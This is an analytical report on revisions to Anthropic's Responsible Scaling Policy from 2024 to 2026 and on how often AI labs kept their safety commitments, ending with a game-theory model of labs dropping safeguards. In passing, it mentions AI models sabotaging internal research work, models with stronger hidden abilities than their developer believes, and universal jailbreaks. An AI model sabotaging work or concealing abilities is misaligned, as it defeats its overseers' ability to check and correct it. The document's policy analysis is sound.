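Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it changed how it would decide which safeguards a model needed. The changelog at the back of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the changes.

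Under the 2023 policy, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have automatically required stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic runs more tests and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but does not have to apply them yet. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold while still working out what the dangers were, and that it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered, justified ASL-3 safeguards.

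Anthropic also relaxed its testing rules. It had required a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a finished model, and it extended that interval to six months. It dropped specific requirements to spend 1% of compute on drawing out a model's best performance and to keep a sixfold safety margin below each threshold, and replaced them with more general ones.

Anthropic had already missed some of these targets, and it published a list of four lapses with the new version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some autonomy tests without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and failed to design its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it responded to the ones involving the deadline and the margin by relaxing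 those rules.

Anthropic had decent reasons for this. It found that the three-month cycle pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their tests, and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how big the margin should be. It also made the policy stricter in other ways. It added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research, and it now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

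A more important change, made in a footnote to version 2.0, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. GovAI concludes that this clause made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. The changelog lists eleven changes for version 2.0 but not this one, so judged by the changelog alone, the change was silent by Zhu's test. It came sixteen months before Anthropic openly restructured the promise.

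### The missing definition of ASL-4

To keep its promise to pause until its safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to know which safeguards it needed. In 2023 it defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 largely undefined, because the models that would need it were several generations away. To avoid reaching ASL-4 unprepared, it promised to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

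Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in levels, since a model could become dangerous in biology well before it could automate research. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Seven weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of backing away from its 2023 commitment, because it still had not defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had already specified the thresholds that would require safeguards stronger than ASL-3. Version 2.1 did include such thresholds, one for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons of mass destruction and another for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

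That reply addresses only part of the criticism. A threshold describes an ability, but Anthropic had promised to define the evaluations, the tests that would show whether a model had that ability. The safeguards were also vague, and Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its higher levels were still "largely undefined". So outsiders in May 2025 knew roughly which abilities would trigger ASL-4, but had only a partial idea of how Anthropic would detect them or what it would then have to do.

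Anthropic withdrew the promise before releasing Opus 4, so it did not break it, and it disclosed the withdrawal in the changelog. The entry on its website, however, described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the commitment it replaced.

### The insider rule

Version 2.2, which removed the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4.

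Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. He also thought the change might be large, because Anthropic seemed to count anyone with access to systems that process model weights as a sophisticated insider. That group could be a sizeable share of an AI company's technical staff.

Anthropic argued that ASL-3 did not need to stop these people. The weapons threshold concerns large numbers of users getting a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought theft was less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question. It also thought few employees could steal a model. For models that automate AI research, it was worried mainly about the models sabotaging work inside the company, which they could do without being stolen.

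The argument about automated research seems sound. The argument about weapons is weaker, because an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give many people the unguarded access that Anthropic feared. Anthropic could not fix this afterwards, as it could a jailbreak. The argument therefore depends on such thefts being very unlikely, and Anthropic gave no figure for how many employees could carry one out.

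The timing also counts against Anthropic. In October 2024 it had reviewed which attackers ASL-3 should cover, and its argument for the change relied on nothing learned since. Most likely, it found that it could not fully meet the old standard by the release date, though it has not said so. It did announce that it was narrowing the commitment and gave its reasons. Some of its security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, would still hinder an employee trying to steal them.

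### What the ASL-3 activation achieved

Anthropic had to meet two standards for Opus 4, one for security and one for deployment. It had been preparing for both since at least October 2024, when it published a non-binding plan. For deployment, it planned four layers of protection: 

1. access controls, with looser safeguards for vetted users such as safety testers;
2. classifiers that check requests and answers as they happen;
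3. slower monitoring that analyses the model's answers more closely;
4. a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

The security plan included decoys such as fake model weights, so that an intruder who went looking for the real ones would set off an alarm.

In 2026, Anthropic said that the activation had been feasible and its costs reasonable. It wrote that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy, and that some other companies had since adopted similar defences against biological weapons. This is the company's own assessment, but the classifiers exist and Anthropic still uses them. The activation is good evidence that a deadline tied to a product launch can get safety work done. It does not show whether Anthropic would have paused, because the safeguards were ready in time by the company's revised standard.

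### How version 3.0 works

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei a deadline in the Pentagon dispute. Version 3.0 has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. The table summarises both lists as they stand in version 3.4.

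| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals, small teams and opportunistic thieves can't use the model to cause a catastrophe |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with security against state-level theft |
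| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong case that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated AI research | Research better security, log and monitor all critical development work, and test models' alignment | Make a strong case that states, malicious insiders and the models themselves can't cause a catastrophe |

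Under the recommendations for automated research, a developer would have to restrict its own staff, including the chief executive, so that none of them could misuse its models. In its old policy, Anthropic had presented some of the current recommendations as its own commitments.

GovAI notes that Anthropic weakened its commitment to add stronger safeguards later, but did not lower any it already had. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors did not keep up, whereas it now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new policy also omits nuclear and radiological weapons, along with a reference to cyber attacks, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold.

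To make up for this, Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and grades its own progress. It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one just because it cannot meet it. One goal was to find jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for this, compared the results with those of programmes run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

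Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskier internal ones. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than sixty pages on misaligned models. It also lists reasons its conclusions might be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

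Anthropic may also argue that a model is acceptable because competitors' models already create much of the same risk. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide.

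The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report almost unredacted and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

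### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, which sets out three situations:

1. Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
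2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
3. A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Appendix A obliges Anthropic to do more when its competitors are careful, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause allows OpenAI to do less when others are careless. But suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to develop highly capable models, and one of the competitors is reckless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor is careful. When Anthropic has no clear lead, one reckless company is enough to release it from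 any promise to delay. This is probably the situation in which a delay would be hardest and most people would want to know what Anthropic would do.

Both promises to delay also cover only highly capable models. If a model could help design a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research, Anthropic would have to provide the protections in its own plan, but Appendix A would not require it to delay. GovAI says it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not carry out its own plan.

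### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. That mostly did not happen, partly because the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests are not enough to determine how dangerous a model is. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

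Anthropic also wrote that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. It thought some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible without government help. It cited the research institute RAND, which defines a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states but considers it "currently not possible".

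Anthropic's other main argument was that it made little sense to bind itself alone while its rivals pressed ahead, as Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME. In the policy, the company argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

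GovAI summarises another argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. If a company would have to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause after declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a reason to decide that the model has not crossed it. The public then gets a misleading picture of the risk.

Some evidence suggests that this pressure was real. The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it removed the threshold in version 3.0 of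 the policy. But Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

### Replies to those reasons

GovAI's main worry is that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks now that the promise is gone. Releasing a model in breach of such a well-known promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Because a pause would have been costly, it would have convincingly signaled that the danger was serious, and it might have moved other companies and governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but defends the release anyway will not have the same effect.

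A strong objection to Kaplan is that he treats other companies' behaviour as fixed, when one purpose of the original promise was to change it. However, the promise's effect on those companies is hard to predict. They might have responded to a pause by taking Anthropic's customers.

If the old footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards when competitors were careless, Anthropic could have kept up with them without dropping its promise to pause. GovAI still preferred an open withdrawal, because using the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little risk, even when it was adding a lot. GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would actually pause.

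That may be right about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but it doesn't excuse how the company had described the policy until then. GovAI says that many people thought the pause promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Even in its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic wrote of "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never stated outright that the pause promise was gone. Karnofsky was blunter in a personal post, where he called the move away from it the biggest change in version 3.0. The policy's introduction also makes the direction of the change clear, so the change counts as announced.

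Anthropic could also have promised more without risking its competitive position. GovAI suggests setting minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability level. Neither would have required Anthropic to pause while others continued. The argument about incentives doesn't rule them out either, since a spending minimum costs the same whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

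### Four more versions by July

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, made explicit that the company may pause in situations that Appendix A does not cover. The company would "strongly consider" pausing in those situations to make its models safer, but did not promise to do so.

Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously a model crossed it by significantly helping a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the damage only has to be comparable to the pandemic's, but the model must be capable enough to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the work.

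Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page. It requires the company to disclose when it has redacted something from a Risk Report. It also lets Anthropic share the full report with as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance had to see it. The company gave its growth and the sensitivity of the material as reasons.

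The July revision also changed the threshold for automated AI research, which now determines when the promises in Appendix A apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if AI is doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. In the policy's example, if progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

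Until July, Anthropic compared the pace of progress only with what it would expect if AI were not helping. The pace must now also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose the fastest earlier pace was ninefold a year, and that without AI's help progress would since have slowed to threefold. If AI keeps the pace at ninefold, it is double what it would otherwise be, because two years of threefold progress is ninefold (3 × 3). That would have satisfied this part of the April test, but the July test would require 81-fold progress a year (9 × 9).

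Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect AI progress speeding up further AI research, and that a steady pace of progress is not a sign of this. The distinction is sensible, but it made the threshold harder to reach as the company was getting close to it.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

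In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put AI-driven acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

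Readers cannot easily check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is both a safety reason and a commercial one. METR could still disclose that there were redactions, which it could not have done if Anthropic had assessed itself.

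Events roughly fit Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Anthropic declared that it had met its most serious threshold when doing so would not trigger an automatic pause. It based the declaration on forecasts, before its current models had clearly reached the threshold. A company trying to avoid the declaration could have waited. But the legal duty to warn investors about risks may have influenced the decision as much as the new policy did.

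The declaration commits Anthropic to its own plan for automated research, but it probably does not trigger a delay under Appendix A. For a delay, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors had contained the risk. Anthropic has not claimed to have either.

Anthropic did choose to delay some models that month. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that block misuse were not yet good enough for them. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. The concerns included hacking, for which the policy has no separate threshold.

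The November delay is the kind of pause that Anthropic promised in 2023, and it came at a real commercial cost. It suggests that the company may still stop when its safeguards fall behind, even though it no longer has to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Its length depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, whereas the 2023 policy would have required the company to wait until its safeguards met a published standard.

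## How often the labs kept their commitments

All seven cases involve a commitment that a lab softened or reversed, so they can't show how often this happens. The same seven cases could have come from labs that kept nearly all their commitments or broke most of them. Estimating a rate requires a full list of commitments and a check of whether each one was kept.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on the eight White House commitments. They covered all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, which include Apple, which joined in July 2024, but not xAI.

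### Scoring the White House commitments

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The commitment on publishing reports, for example, became seven indicators, including ones on a model's limitations and the results of safety tests. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording, since it is hard to say what counts as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy".

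The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, and Apple came last with 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. The table gives the results for the four frontier labs that signed.

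| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | All 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Securing model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
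| Publishing reports on models | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading because half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and they got full marks by default. Anthropic was one of them, and without the four points it got this way, it would have met 20 of 26 indicators, or 77%. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, which is still the highest score for any commitment.

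Publishing reports came next. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, both through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Securing model weights came last. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders.

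An earlier check had similar results. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on sharing information, publishing reports and encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

### What the scores can and cannot show

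Google, for example, scored zero for protecting its model weights. The White House text asks companies to store and work with weights "in an appropriately secure environment". To get the point, a company had to disclose security controls designed specifically for model weights, and general good practice in cyber security did not count. The researchers found no such disclosure about Gemini.

Google very likely protects the weights of its best models, since they are among its most valuable trade secrets, but it did not describe its controls. It had not promised to, because only the commitment on reports requires publication. The zero therefore shows only that outsiders could not confirm that Google had kept its promise. Companies also have a decent reason to say little about security, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each disclosed enough for two of the three points.

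The scoring method can also be too generous. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework. By then it had closed the Superalignment team, and Fortune had reported that the team never got the compute it was promised. Neither could lower the score, because the researchers did not use press reports and gave credit for a positive step even if the company had also done something that contradicted it.

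A good score is also weak evidence of how a company will handle its next model. Google met six of the seven reporting indicators, based on documents for Gemini 1.0 and other models. Less than three months after the cut-off date, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

So 53% is roughly the share of promises that a careful reader could have confirmed as kept from the companies' own documents. The share actually kept could be higher, because companies do things they don't publish, or lower, because some of the published steps were small.

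The version that Wang and colleagues presented at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society has the same main results. Its abstract gives the overall average as 54%, but the body gives 53.3%, like the other version. In both versions, the average for model weights is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir's score, which is zero in the summary grid but three out of three in the detailed tables. The tables give Palantir full points by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Adding those points raises the average from 16.7% to 22.9%, which is still the lowest of the eight commitments.

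### The White House commitments after Biden

President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments Biden's administration had obtained from companies "were not undone". The commitments were meant to last until new regulation was introduced.

A new administration also had little to dismantle, because the White House had never set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises or to inform the public. Biden's officials had said they would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but that pressure presumably ended when they left office.

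In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website without announcing it. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it remained committed to them and that its website still described the work it had done to meet them. It said it would add a section showing where that work matched the commitments, to avoid further confusion.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because deleting a web page does not change what a company does, and Anthropic never said it was withdrawing. But the removal came weeks after a change of government, and the company explained it only after others noticed. The removal also made the commitments harder to check. Wang and colleagues singled out the page where Anthropic tracked its commitments as a model for other companies, because it matched each promise to the actions the company had taken. They date that page to 2024, so their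 praise probably describes it before the removal.

### How many companies published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because a company has either published one or not. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) gives the same number but warns that implementation can be mixed.

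Two of the twelve, Magic and NVIDIA, were not among the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, so ten of the original sixteen had published a framework by ten months after the deadline. The six that had not were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies have joined the commitments since the summit, so the rate for all twenty signatories may differ.

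All five frontier labs published something, although xAI only had a draft by the deadline. But the Seoul text also required thresholds and a promise to halt. METR's comparison makes it possible to count how many companies put these in their frameworks:

| What the company had published by December 2025 | Original signatories, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 10 |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 8 |
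| A framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. Amazon and xAI had capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but no conditions for halting development. Naver had no capability thresholds, and Cohere had neither thresholds nor halting conditions. Cohere's framework deals mostly with harms such as malware and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes.

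This count is stricter than the Seoul text in one respect, because the text allows a company to set a risk threshold that isn't defined by a model's capabilities. The count is also lenient, since it includes conditions that are vague or easy for the company to change.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more recent events. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

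| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades measure how safe the reviewers considered each company's practices, not whether it kept its commitments. A company that promised nothing and did nothing would get a failing grade without breaking a commitment. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause a few months earlier, but it still ranked first because it did more than the others in most areas.

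The Future of Life Institute reports in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if their models approached certain limits. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. All four were among the six companies that had the full set of halting conditions in METR's comparison seven months earlier.

The institute is not neutral, since it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI and says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is an exaggeration, because OpenAI still requires safeguards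 before it releases a dangerous model, and Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections.

The reviewers' opinions affect the grades much more than they affect the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new policies. It would be hard to tell whether one or two severe reviewers lowered a grade, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The reviewers also did not consider evidence from after 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's slowdown in August or Anthropic's delay in November.

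Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt its models and can build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The point about customers has some force, since a developer cannot control what happens to a model that people have downloaded. But customers' controls do not stop a malicious user who never installs them. Mistral had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and in July 2026 the institute was still urging it to publish a full one. Meta, which also released weights, did publish a framework.

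Mistral was one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, along with xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The four may therefore have lost some credit for work they have not made public.

### How typical the seven cases are

No study has measured what share of all their safety promises the labs have kept, but the available figures suggest that it varies widely by type of promise. The leading labs could usually show that they had done something to meet their commitments to test models, publish reports and reward people who find flaws. Most of these commitments required little of them, and the wording often allowed a modest effort to count as compliance.

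Promises to hold back a model have fared much worse. Five of the nine companies in the index had published safety frameworks. Four of them weakened their promises to pause, and the fifth, xAI, deleted its numerical limits on deployment that June. The changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were therefore typical of the frontier labs. But a lab that weakens such a promise may still act on it. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. Both made real sacrifices to do so.

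OpenAI's and Google's decisions to loosen their limits on military work also look typical. The institute lists Anthropic and Meta with them as companies that banned military uses and then reversed course. That overstates the change, since Google had never ruled out all military work and Anthropic kept two restrictions, but all four have loosened their limits.

It is harder to say how common the other cases are. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses to restrict criticism by former staff, and the institute criticises Meta for actively enforcing one. OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity may still have been unusual, and the employment lawyer who spoke to Vox thought it was. Neither the White House study nor METR's survey covers pledges of computing power, so OpenAI's 20% promise is weak evidence of how other labs would treat a similar one.

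## How far commercial pressure explains the reversals

Companies usually save money or win business when they give up a safety promise, so commercial pressure is the obvious explanation. The table compares the reason each company gave with what it stood to gain.

| Case | Form of promise | How it gave way | Announced? | Reason given | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge | One-off announcement | Unmet for the team, narrowed overall | No | It always covered safety work across the company | Chips for products and other research |
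| OpenAI's exit agreements | No specific promise, only a claim to openness | Conduct fell short, then improved | Yes, the improvement | Altman said he had not known about the equity clause | Less public criticism |
| OpenAI's military ban | Usage policy | Withdrawn, with a narrower ban kept | No | Clarity, then national security work | Military customers |
| Google's weapons and surveillance pledge | Company principles | Withdrawn | Partly | Global competition, and democracies should lead | Defence contracts |
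| Safety reports | Promises to governments, and xAI's own framework | Late or unmet; xAI broke a rule, then withdrew it | No | The model was a preview, not frontier, or meant for coding | Earlier releases and less work |
| OpenAI's framework rewrite | Safety framework | Narrowed and made conditional | Mostly | Better tests, frequent releases, careless rivals | Faster launches and freedom to match rivals |
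| Anthropic's promise to pause | If-then commitment | Conditional in 2024, withdrawn in 2026 | Not in 2024, yes in 2026 | Rivals pressing ahead, no regulation | No duty to stop while rivals continue |

The last column lists incentives, which a company may not have acted on. Anthropic was the most open about commercial pressure. It told Business Insider that its 2026 decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

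### A game between two labs

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios based on game theory, includes one about two invented companies, OrionAI and NovaMind. Each must decide whether to enforce strict safeguards against criminals or quietly loosen them. A company that enforces strict safeguards loses some lucrative but risky customers. Each company does best if only it loosens its safeguards, and worst if only its rival does.

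In an invented example, two labs each earn 10 a year before any other gains or losses, and each lab's safeguard costs 2. If only one lab drops its safeguard, it takes business worth 3 from the other. Each dropped safeguard also costs both labs 2 apiece in expected losses from accidents, scandals and new regulation, because the public blames the whole industry.

| | Lab B keeps its safeguard | Lab B drops it |
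|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps its safeguard** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **Lab A drops it** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to keep a safeguard. If B keeps its safeguard, A's payoff is 11 if it drops its own and 8 if it keeps it. If B drops its safeguard, A's payoff is 6 if it drops its own and 3 if it keeps it. A gains 3 by dropping its safeguard whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both labs drop their safeguards and get 6 each, although they would have got 8 each by keeping them. Promising beforehand to keep the safeguard does not change these payoffs.

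In this example, a lab with no rival would gain nothing by dropping its safeguard, because it would save 2 but add 2 in expected losses. The only incentive to drop the safeguard is therefore the chance to take customers from a rival.

The labs could instead each promise to keep their safeguard if the other does. With the numbers above, these promises fail because A still does better by dropping its safeguard while B keeps its own. Suppose outside testers check both labs, and the government stops buying from a lab whose safeguards are weaker than its rival's, which costs that lab 4. If both labs drop their safeguards, neither loses the 4, because the government has to buy from one of them anyway.

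Dropping the safeguard alone now brings 7 instead of 11. A prefers to keep its safeguard if B does (8 against 7) and to drop it if B does (6 against 3), so the conditional promises can hold. But A has to trust B. If A thinks B will keep its safeguard with probability *p*, keeping its own is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) and dropping it is worth 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*). Keeping is better only if A thinks B is more than 75% likely to keep its safeguard.

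A body that tests every lab's models could provide some of that trust. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September 2026, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks grew out of a July essay in which Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers.

Real labs also choose repeatedly whether to keep a safeguard, which can lead them to keep conditional promises even without a penalty for breaking them. With the original numbers, a lab that drops its safeguard gains 3 in the first year. If its rival then does the same, both get 6 a year instead of 8, so the first lab loses 2 a year and is worse off after two years of retaliation. But if the rival takes two years to notice, the first lab gains 6 and is worse off only after more than three years of retaliation.

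*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found a similar effect in a more careful model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. When this risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint can both be stable, and at high levels, racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

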